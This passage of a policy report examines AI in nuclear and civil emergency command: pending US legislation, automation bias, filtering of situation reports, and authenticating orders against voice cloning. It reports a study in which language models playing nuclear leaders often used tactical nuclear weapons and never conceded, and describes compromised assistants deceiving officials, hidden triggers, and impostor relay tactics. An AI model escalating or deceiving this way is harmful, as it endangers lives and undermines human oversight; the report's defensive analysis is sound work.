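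The bill also lists nuclear targeting and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior official could approve, although a later section bans both outright. The ban would probably prevail, because it has no exception for senior approval, but the drafters should remove the overlap. González, quoted in Responsible Statecraft in defence of the bill, called it misleading to suggest that it would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That is fair for most of the listed uses, such as recommending targets for conventional strikes, which would be allowed with approval from an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The bill's definition of high-consequence use also mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but its list of compulsory categories does not. Software that analyses missile warnings might therefore need approval only if the defense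 secretary decided that it did.

Neither text appears to have become law. The House passed its own version of the defence act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to start debate on its version fell short of the threshold, 50 to 46. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the defence act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. Even if the Senate passes the bill, the nuclear ban would have to survive negotiations with the House. According to Liang, the House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and would leave it more discretion.

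| Step | Section 1638 (law) | Senate committee text (not law) | Gillibrand's bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Network security encouraged, analysis unaddressed | No ban | No ban, may need senior approval |
| Conference | Unaddressed | No ban | No ban, may need senior approval |
| Options | AI in planning encouraged | No ban | AI barred from selecting targets |
| Decision | Assumes that the president decides | AI barred | AI may not replace human judgement |
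| Order | AI should not weaken the checking of orders | No ban | No ban, may need senior approval |
| Execution | Human action expected | Unclear | AI barred |

### AI models as nuclear leaders

If AI is allowed to prepare the options, its tendencies matter even when a person makes the decision. To study these tendencies, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

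On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the affected side was told.

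Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times.

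Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. It also used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The study cannot show how human commanders would behave, with or without AI advice, because no people played. The models also acted as leaders, and a model might behave differently as an adviser. With 21 games, a single choice can noticeably change a percentage, and the companies have since released newer models. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario. That comparison is more relevant, but it does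 not measure how experts decide after reading a model's advice.

A military staff could run that experiment by giving one group of officers options written by an AI system and another group options written by people, then comparing the options and the officers' choices. Until somebody does, planners who use AI to draft options could require every list to include waiting and at least one way of backing down. This would take almost no effort and would guard against the gap Payne found.

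### From missiles to floods and blackouts

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Nearly all the rules on AI concern the second requirement. That is a reasonable priority for nuclear weapons, because wrongly holding back is usually less dangerous than wrongly launching. But in a flood or a blackout, failing to give an order can kill as many people as giving a bad one. A rule for civil command must therefore ensure that officials can still give orders, as well as stop software from giving them. The nuclear texts offer little guidance on succession, delegation and evacuation orders.

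**Succession.** In the invented operations centre, the energy minister is on an aeroplane while the grid companies wait for a decision on the third region. A rule that a person must decide does not specify which person. Suppose the AI assistant holds the list of successors and tracks who is reachable. If the assistant is down, the staff may not know who comes next. If it wrongly reports that the deputy minister has taken charge, everyone waits for an order that the deputy does not know he has to give. An attacker who controlled the assistant could tell the deputy and the interior minister that each of them was in command, and they would then give the grid companies contradictory orders in good faith.

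A printed list would prevent most of this. It would give the names in order and a condition staff can check themselves, such as 15 minutes without contact by two named routes. Whoever takes over would then telephone the others on the list. Somebody has to update the list whenever an official changes jobs, but that is a small task.

Ministers can also delegate limited powers in advance. The centre's director might have standing authority to disconnect up to 200,000 customers for four hours, with anything larger reserved for the minister. Some powers can sensibly go to machines, because a grid may need to shed load within seconds. Applying the Senate committee's nuclear rule literally to the grid would bar AI from any decision to disconnect customers, even where AI-controlled load shedding would prevent a wider collapse.

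The rules on air defence in Gillibrand's bill are a better model. The bill would allow weapons that select their own targets to defend bases, vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The weapons could fire only at equipment, within fixed limits of time and place, and under an operator able to stop them. A weapon that could not finish within those limits would have to stop or request the operator's input. An energy ministry could write similar terms for software that sheds load, specifying the areas, the maximum amount and the time after which the software must request a person's input. Someone must then be available to respond. If only the minister can do so and she is on a flight, the ministry has the problem that Freeman sees in the US–China hotline. The authority to respond therefore has to extend to whoever is on duty at 6.00 in the morning.

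Suppose a town needs five hours to evacuate, and an AI system forecasts that the river will flood it at 18.00. The mayor must give the order by 13.00. At 11.00 the system fails, and engineers need three hours to make a forecast by hand, so theirs arrives at 14.00, an hour too late. The mayor has kept full legal authority over the decision throughout, but at the deadline she has no current forecast on which to base it.

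She could have agreed a simpler rule with the engineers beforehand: if the water at an upstream bridge passes four metres on a gauge that a person can read, she orders the evacuation without waiting for a forecast. Some evacuations would be unnecessary, and the town would accept that as degraded service while the system is down.

Gillibrand's bill lists what an accountable decision-maker should have, which makes it a useful test for the mayor. The list includes documented aims, training in how the system fails, the information needed to understand its important outputs (as far as technically feasible), the practical ability to pause or override it, and a procedure for raising doubts with somebody else. The mayor could have all of these and still miss her deadline, because if she switches off a forecast she still needs another one. The bill separately requires fallback procedures before officials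 approve a system. For civil command, the test should also require a fallback that gives the decision-maker the minimum facts without AI in time to decide.

### What each view would require

Supporters of the final-decision view would want a list of orders that only a named person may give. The Biden–Xi statement and the Senate committee's ban are similar limits for nuclear weapons. In the operations centre, the list would include disconnecting a region, ordering an evacuation and declaring that a successor has taken over. This view would not require a rule like the mayor's river gauge.

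An AI-free core would demand much more of nuclear command. Officers would have to be able to judge sensor data, hold the conference, present options and send the order with every AI system switched off. The British and French wording comes closest to this, although people can be involved in an action without being able to perform it alone. People lose skills they do not practise. The Senate committee's draft would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". For civil command, the core would consist of the printed list of successors, the written delegations, the trigger levels and regular practice in using them.

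Supporters of managed reliance would like much of the approval process in Gillibrand's bill. Before using a high-consequence system, the department would have to test it in realistic conditions, including against an adversary where feasible. The department would also need logs, continuous monitoring and trained operators. Supporters would probably object to a complete ban on AI in nuclear targeting. In civil emergencies they would rely on tested software with fixed limits, and on a second forecasting system for the river.

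The three camps are closer on civil command than on nuclear command, because most of what an AI-free core needs for civil command fits on a few sheets of paper. A government with those sheets can still use AI for forecasts and options, so supporters of managed reliance would give up very little by agreeing to them. An operations centre can test the sheets by turning off the AI assistant, treating the minister as unreachable and timing how long the grid companies wait for a valid order.

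## Situational awareness: whether officials can judge what AI has selected for them

The mayor's river gauge gives her one fact she can check without software. A national operations centre needs hundreds of facts at once about places its staff cannot see, and nobody there has time to read every report, so someone or something has to choose what reaches the director. If an AI system makes that choice, the director can judge what it shows her, but she will find it much harder to judge what it left out.

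### How a report disappears

Suppose the operations centre receives 4,000 messages in the first hours after the attack on the grid. One is from a nurse at a rural hospital, who writes in a minority language that the generator has three hours of fuel left. The centre's AI assistant handles the messages in five steps.

1. Collecting: it gathers emails, sensor readings, satellite pictures and social media posts.
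2. Filtering: it discards duplicates, rumours and anything it rates as unimportant, which leaves 300 messages.
3. Translating: it puts those 300 into the official language.
4. Summarising: it condenses them into 20 lines.
5. Forecasting: it estimates which hospitals will need help by evening.

Staff have a fair chance of catching a mistake at most of these steps. If a broken phone mast stops the nurse's message from arriving, an official with a list of hospitals can see that one has not reported. If the assistant mistranslates three hours as thirty, staff can check the original, which is on file beside the translation. If the summary leaves the hospital out, an analyst who compares its 20 lines with the 300 messages will find the omission.

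But if the filter discards the message, the same analyst finds nothing wrong, because the summary agrees with everything she can see. The forecast then treats the hospital as safe. Any later check that starts from the 300 messages will also miss the omission.

A random sample of the discarded messages can easily miss the important ones. If ten of the 3,700 matter, a sample of 100 has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. A list of places that should have reported works better, because staff can phone every hospital missing from the summary.

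Even complete data may not answer the director's question. SAPEA, in the European academies' review of December 2025, points out that satellite images can show how far a flood has spread but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water. The results also depend on the method of analysis. The academies describe two rankings of communes in Burkina Faso by how vulnerable their people are, one from an established index and one from a statistical method that looked for patterns in the data. Both used the same datasets, yet many of the communes ranked most vulnerable in one were among the least vulnerable in the other, and an official who saw only one ranking would have no reason to doubt it.

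The EU's AI Act classes software that prioritises the dispatch of ambulances or fire engines as high-risk. According to SAPEA, the Act's high-risk list does not currently cover general tools for early warning or situational awareness unless they directly affect dispatch or involve public benefits and services. An AI assistant that discards a hospital's message could therefore face lighter rules than one that ranks emergency calls.

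### What a second warning is worth

Officials who doubt a report usually look for another one. The value of the second report depends on whether it could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. Over ten million nights, the system would, on average, detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

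| What officials have | Nights with an attack | Nights without one | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| One warning | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| A second warning from an independent system | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| A second reading of the same feed | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |

A single warning from this very accurate system is probably false, because attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them ten to one. A second system with its own sensors would confirm nearly all the real attacks and repeat only one false alarm in a thousand. Officials would learn nothing from having more people or programs read the same feed, because each reading would repeat every false alarm.

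Many real pairs of systems fall between these two cases. Suppose one false alarm in ten has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second system, such as faulty data from a supplier that both use. Even this small overlap lowers the chance that two warnings mean a real attack from 99% to about 49%.

Officials also draw conclusions from the absence of warnings. When this system is working and gives no warning, the chance of an attack falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. If an attacker can suppress the warnings, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000, and officials who trusted the silence would underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

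### The false warnings of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack because NORAD's computers supplied them too. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

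On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Because all five reports came from the same satellites, they were also closer to one warning than to five independent ones. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

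The Soviet Union's ground radars were a separate source of information, and they never showed any missiles. But a radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, so Petrov had to decide before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. Separate sensors had corrected the warning in 1979, but in 1983 they only supported a judgement that a sceptical officer had already made.

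### How often people accept wrong advice

Petrov doubted his system, and researchers have tested how often other people do the same. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing shape, within seven or ten seconds. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

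People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

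In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

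West Point's training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it, since the cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the public. Both groups also did not switch to correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably doesn't show widespread distrust of AI. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many rounds in which people already had the right answer.

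Both rejecting an automated system's correct advice and relying on its errors can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people and happened partly because an automated aid made an error and military practice favoured the automated settings.

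Specialists also sometimes follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

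*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much bigger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong so often, so these figures do not predict ordinary practice. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* may have done better partly because they had settled on their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

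People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. A later article by Spatola, probably based on that experiment, reports that people who had come to rely on direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no sample size or error rates, so it does not show how large the effect was.

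Organisations may struggle more to motivate human checkers as AI systems become more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon presented in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An officer who checks 100 entries per shift finds about one error every shift if the AI gets one entry in 100 wrong. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, she finds about one every hundred shifts and has less reason to keep looking.

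Experienced crisis staff may resist wrong advice better than the average participant in studies of automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

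However, these results do not show what would happen to the nurse's message, because the people judging aircraft, tissue samples and mammograms could see the evidence, while an official reading a summary cannot see what the filter removed. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system raised no alert. An agency that plants false entries in an exercise could also remove ten true reports and count how many its staff notice are missing.

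### Where AI improves the picture

Refusing to use AI would also deprive officials of useful information. SAPEA reports that AI models have predicted the global weather, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, more accurately than the best conventional models at ranges of up to ten days. The AI models also run faster and use less energy, so forecasters can update warnings more often. Officials who learn of a flood a day earlier can move people while the roads are still open. They can trust this evidence more than most claims about AI, because they can check each forecast against the actual weather within days.

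After a disaster, AI image-recognition software can also mark damaged buildings on satellite and drone pictures in close to real time. If an earthquake hit a region with 200,000 buildings and an analyst needed ten seconds to assess each one, a team of 50 would need about 11 hours without a break, which is a long time for people trapped under rubble. The pictures remain available, so an analyst can check any building the software marked as intact.

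After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used a research system called ORCHID, which ran on laptops in a control centre inside the disaster zone. Volunteers and machine learning sorted unverified reports and placed them on a map, which helped responders find blocked roads and people in need faster and more precisely than older methods. The system also drafted first plans for responders and warned them when a plan's assumptions no longer held. SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save lives, but gives no measured comparison with a similar response that did not use ORCHID.

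AI can greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven, an AI system that helps to identify targets, performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did during the Iraq war. An army is unlikely to keep the extra staff on standby, so if Maven failed, the 20 people would have to cover far fewer targets.

AI advice helps overall only if it is right often enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without it. Suppose staff are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The AI improves their results only if it is right more than 60% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time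 in ordinary floods would be well worth using, but its accuracy could fall below 60% in a new kind of attack without anyone noticing.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* gives reasons to expect such a fall. Infrastructure failures can combine in ways nobody has seen, as when a blackout stops the phone network and the operator cannot reach its repair crews. An automated system may then fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. An attacker may also have planted a hidden trigger, so that the system works normally until the attack. The paper argues that better technology will not end such surprises, because people can understand some crises only afterwards and others not even then. It bases this argument on earlier research on crises and does not test current systems.

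SAPEA notes progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones, which AI models used to do badly. This is some evidence that AI can handle unusual events, but a record-breaking cyclone obeys the same physics as an ordinary one, while an attacker can deliberately do something new. SAPEA also warns that AI models tend to be overconfident when conditions change, which is when officials most need to know how far to trust them.

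For weather, the academies suggest combining AI with conventional models, which often perform better on events unlike those in the past. The two kinds of model have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that a forecast is right than agreement between two similar AI models. They are not fully independent if they start from the same observations, but a forecasting service that kept only the AI model would lose a useful check.

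### Which independent sources to keep

Some officials already rely on information that bypasses the software. Henry Walke, who directs readiness and response at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said in November 2026 that detecting an emergency is sometimes as simple as taking a phone call, such as one from a clinician reporting a patient with symptoms of Ebola and a link to Central Africa. At the same event, MeriTalk reported, Deena Disraelly of the health department said that deciding whether to wake state or local officials at night still depends mainly on human judgement built on experience. These are conference remarks, and Walke also wanted better technology. But the clinician in his example has examined the patient and speaks directly to the person who answers the phone.

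Telephone reports are therefore the first source worth keeping. The centre should decide in advance whom to call, without help from the AI assistant, and callers should ask what each person has seen first-hand. Four callers can reach 40 hospitals and pumping stations in half an hour if each call takes three minutes. The most important sites also need a radio or satellite phone.

Direct access to some sensors is also worthwhile. Staff cannot read thousands of instruments by eye, but they can read a river gauge, a power grid frequency meter or an unprocessed satellite picture. These readings have to reach the centre by a route that avoids the AI assistant and, where possible, the control systems an attacker might have entered. In 1979 the sensor sites could correct the false warning because the fault was in the NORAD computers.

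The calls and instruments and the AI summary are of little use without a duty officer who can interpret both. She should write a short account of the situation from the calls and instruments before she opens the AI summary, so that the summary does not shape her first judgement. She should then compare the two and follow up every difference, including places that appear in her notes but not in the summary. She needs regular practice, because unused skills fade, and permission to wake the director when the sources disagree. She will sometimes be wrong, as the Vincennes crew were, so a disagreement should lead to a third check where time allows, and her judgement should not automatically prevail.

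The final-decision view is a poor guide for situational awareness because it requires none of this. An AI-free core would need the calls, the instruments and the officer, but only for the few sites in its degraded service. Supporters of managed reliance also have a reason to fund them. Each difference the officer finds between her notes and the summary is a test result for the AI assistant, and without a separate source the centre could not find the reports the filter wrongly discards.

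## Authentication: proving that an order comes from the right person

At 7.40 a caller with the energy minister's voice tells the operations centre to disconnect the third region. The duty officer can telephone substations to learn which have lost power, but she can no longer identify a caller by voice. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, and hours of recordings of ministers are public. To authenticate the order, she has to confirm both that the caller is the minister and that the instruction she hears is the one the minister gave.

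### What impersonators have tried

Since at least 2023, impostors have sent texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). They usually open with a topic the target knows well and then suggest moving to an encrypted app. There they have asked for money, copies of passports, introductions to other people, and codes that would let them copy the target's contact list.

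In June 2025 an impostor imitated the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, according to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*. Observador's *Utilizou inteligência artificial para se fazer passar por Marco Rubio* (2025) reports that the account's name looked like a State Department email address. According to a department cable, the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts. Neither report explains how the impersonation was discovered.

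A more elaborate deception in Singapore cost one person at least S$4.9 million. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* reports that he received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the cabinet secretary, and then an email asking for urgent funds, with a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's signature. He then joined a video call with what seemed to be the prime minister and other officials. After sending the money, he contacted the real cabinet secretary and discovered the fraud. The same fraudsters had produced the message, letter and call, which had seemed to confirm one another.

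Companies with payment controls can also lose money to impersonation. The bank Fideuram reportedly transferred $108 million after fraudsters posed as a bank's chief executive and cloned a lawyer's voice, according to International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026). About €36 million had not been recovered.

Other forgeries target the public. iAfrica's *Nigerian Military Disowns AI-Generated Video of Defence Chief Making Political Statements* reports that in August 2026 Nigeria's military disowned an AI-made video of its defence chief taking sides in politics, and listed its five verified channels. In October a fake video showed an Indian general admitting that China had taken territory. The army exposed it by finding the original footage, a 2023 press briefing about a different border, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indian Army Debunks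 Deepfake Video Targeting Lt Gen Girish Kalia*.

These impostors wanted money, access or influence over public opinion, and none of them tried to give an emergency order. But the caller at 7.40 would need much the same tools, and the centre would have minutes to respond, whereas the Indian army had time to search its archives.

### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices and tested 604 listeners. One group heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" only 11% of the time, so listeners were not answering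 "same" to everything.

The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices; guessing would have given 50%. A duty officer with the same accuracy would obey 39 of every 100 forged orders and refuse 33 of every 100 genuine ones. The clips averaged about five seconds and the speakers were strangers, so an officer who has worked with the minister for years might do better. Listeners were also more accurate when clips were longer or unscripted.

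Knowing the speaker does not guarantee that a listener will detect a cloned voice, though. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, a large share of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of them, participants knew the university professor whose voice had been cloned, yet recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance on average. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software increasingly reproduces, and often took human recordings for artificial ones.

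Training people to detect deepfake speech has had mixed results. The review cites an experiment in which training sessions improved detection, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without making their answers more accurate. An agency would be unwise to depend on trained listeners when better methods are available.

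### Secrets and challenges

An impostor who clones the minister's voice still lacks her knowledge and the objects she carries. The simplest check is therefore a secret word that she and the centre agree on in person before any emergency. The FBI recommends the same precaution to families.

An impostor who does not know the word can still use the cloned voice to get it. He can pose as the minister and ask a junior official for a reminder, or pose as the director and ask the minister to confirm it. Staff therefore need a rule that nobody reveals the word to an incoming caller. Anyone who overhears the word can also use it until it changes. If somebody loses the written copy, the centre has to cancel the word and agree a new one through a channel the impostor cannot join, usually in person.

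People sometimes check a caller's identity by improvising a question. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* mentions a Ferrari executive who stopped a cloned-voice attack this way. The method fails if the attacker can find the answer in a stolen email account, and an officer under pressure may not think of a good question.

Challenge and response avoids using the same secret twice:

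1. The minister and the centre hold identical printed tables, with a random pair of letters in each numbered box.
2. The officer picks a box at random and reads out its number.
3. The caller reads back the letters in that box.
4. The officer compares them with her own table, and both cross out the box.

An impostor can't reuse a recording of yesterday's call because the officer will pick a different box today. If each answer is two random letters, an impostor has a one in 676 chance of guessing it, and the officer should end the call after one wrong answer. If the minister loses her table, she reports it and the centre stops accepting answers from it.

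The method has a weakness that voice cloning makes easier to exploit. An impostor can call the centre posing as the minister, and use another phone to call the minister posing as the centre. He passes the officer's challenge to the minister and repeats her answer to the officer, which makes his order look authentic. To prevent this, the minister should answer challenges only on calls she has made herself, to a number printed on the table.

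Calling back is another useful check. The FBI advises people to find the official's number independently and call it, and the Singapore victim would have kept his money if he had contacted the cabinet secretary before paying. But a callback doesn't work if the minister is on an aeroplane and can't be reached, or if an impostor has taken over her phone and can answer it himself.

### Code cards and what happens when one is lost

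President Kennedy asked how the person who received his instructions for a nuclear strike would verify them, according to the Nuclear Museum. The United States uses a form of challenge and response. The president or an aide carries the "biscuit", a card of random codes that the National Security Agency produces. An officer at the Pentagon reads out a challenge and the president replies from the card. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) report in *The Finger on the Button* that some accounts describe the reply as two letters, such as "Delta-Echo". In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the president has about half a minute to give the order and prove his or her identity.

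The crews who would launch the weapons use different codes. Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010), a post also by Jeffrey Lewis, explains the procedure for submarines. A machine stamps the same random code on two plastic cards and seals both in foil so that nobody sees it. One card goes aboard the submarine and the other stays with Strategic Command, which would open it and copy the code into a launch order. The submarine's officers would open their card and compare the two codes by eye. Lewis thinks it makes sense for people to do this because a code stored in a computer would be vulnerable to hacking.

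An attacker can't use a cloned voice to get past such a card except by persuading somebody to open one and read out the code. The foil also shows whether anybody has opened the card. A secretly copied code is more dangerous than a lost one because nobody knows to cancel it.

According to several memoirs, presidents or their aides have misplaced the biscuit. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that President Clinton's codes were missing for months and that this would have made a retaliatory strike impossible. Lewis doubts parts of the story and disagrees with the conclusion. The president's codes show that an order has authority, while commanders hold the separate codes that unlock weapons. Losing the biscuit would make it very hard to convince officers that an order was lawful, but it would not disable the weapons. Procedures exist for replacing compromised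 codes.

Civil planners face the same two dangers when a minister loses her card, because an impostor may use it and she can no longer prove who she is. Cancelling the card stops the impostor, but the next person on the printed succession list also needs a card to give orders in her place. Otherwise, a lost card could delay an evacuation order as much as an attack could.

### Two people

The two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a dangerous act alone. In American missile silos the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, as President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. Lewis and Tertrais describe other versions, such as having an official verify each order alongside the person giving it, or having separate chains of command each send part of an order. Until at least the early 1990s, Russia's General Staff and its commanders had to send different codes to the nuclear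 forces.

For the third region, the centre could require codes from both the minister and the head of the grid regulator, on separate calls. An impostor would then need two secrets. If the centre required only two voices, one person could clone both. Several familiar faces on a video call may also be the work of one fraudster. MustShareNews' *Deepfakes of PM Wong & other senior govt officials* reports that the Singapore police concluded that one main account had broadcast all the officials on the fake call.

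The two-person rule also protects against an official who makes a mistake or acts in bad faith, which a code card cannot do. It does not help when both people have read the same false summary. If one of them loses a code or cannot be reached, a genuine order cannot go through, so each needs a deputy. American nuclear forces apply the rule to carrying out an order but not to the president's decision to give one.

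### Signatures made on a device

A spoken code proves little about the exact words of an order, whereas a cryptographic signature also protects the text. The minister carries a small device, such as a smart card, that holds a secret number, called a private key, for signing orders. The centre holds a matching public key, which it can use to check her signatures but not to make them.

1. The minister writes an order with the date, time and a serial number.
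2. Her computer reduces the text to a short string of characters, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered a word.
3. She enters a PIN, and the device combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
4. The centre's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits both her key and the text it received.

If an attacker changes "third region" to "second region", the check fails. If he resends yesterday's order, its serial number shows that it is a repeat. He can relay messages between the minister and the centre, but he cannot alter them undetected. The software uses ordinary arithmetic and needs no AI.

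An impostor using a cloned voice cannot forge the minister's digital signature, but can persuade her to sign something. The impostor can also persuade a help desk that she has lost her card and needs a new one sent to a different address, so staff should replace cards only in person. If a card really is lost, whoever finds it still needs the PIN, but the issuer must cancel the card's key and tell everyone who checks signatures. A centre cut off from the network might go on accepting the cancelled key.

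If an AI assistant prepares the order and is compromised, it could show the minister one text on her screen and send another to the card. She would therefore need to read the order on a separate display that the assistant cannot change. Signatures also require working computers at both ends, so a centre that uses them still needs paper code tables.

### Why an AI detector is not an independent check

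Software can check a recording for traces of AI, but Barrington and colleagues point out that these tools mostly work after a call rather than during it. Even a faster tool would rely on the same audio the duty officer hears, so a voice clone good enough to fool her may also fool the detector.

An impostor can also practise against a detector if he can obtain a copy. Suppose it misses one clone in ten, and each new version of a clone has the same independent chance of getting through. If he makes 50 versions, the chance that at least one will pass is better than 99%, and he can use that one on the call. He cannot practise against a code table, because he does not know the answers.

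Detection systems also work poorly for African languages and contexts, according to iAfrica, so a government there could have less protection than it would expect from a product's published accuracy. A more careful fraudster could avoid the flaws that exposed the Singapore video, such as lips that did not match the speech.

Even a perfect deepfake detector could not prove that an order comes from the minister, because it checks only whether the audio or video was made with AI. It would pass a replayed recording of the real minister or a call from a skilled human mimic. An attacker who controls the detector can also approve his own calls and label the real minister a fake. Detectors are still worth using on suspicious public videos, where investigators have more time and can look for the original footage.

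### Who can carry a card

Authentication is the easiest case for supporters of an AI-free core to make. Perhaps 60 people in a country can order a regional disconnection or a large evacuation, and giving each of them and a deputy a printed authentication table would require little beyond time to practise. Authentication also matters under the final-decision view, because a director who is tricked into obeying an impostor still satisfies the rule that a person must decide.

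Supporters of managed reliance can reply that most government contact does not involve 60 known people. No agency could exchange secret words with every citizen. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) reports that India received about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025, with no separate count for cloned voices. The Indian government is supporting projects to detect forged audio and video automatically, including one for voices in real time. Seth still tells readers to hang up and call back on a saved number.

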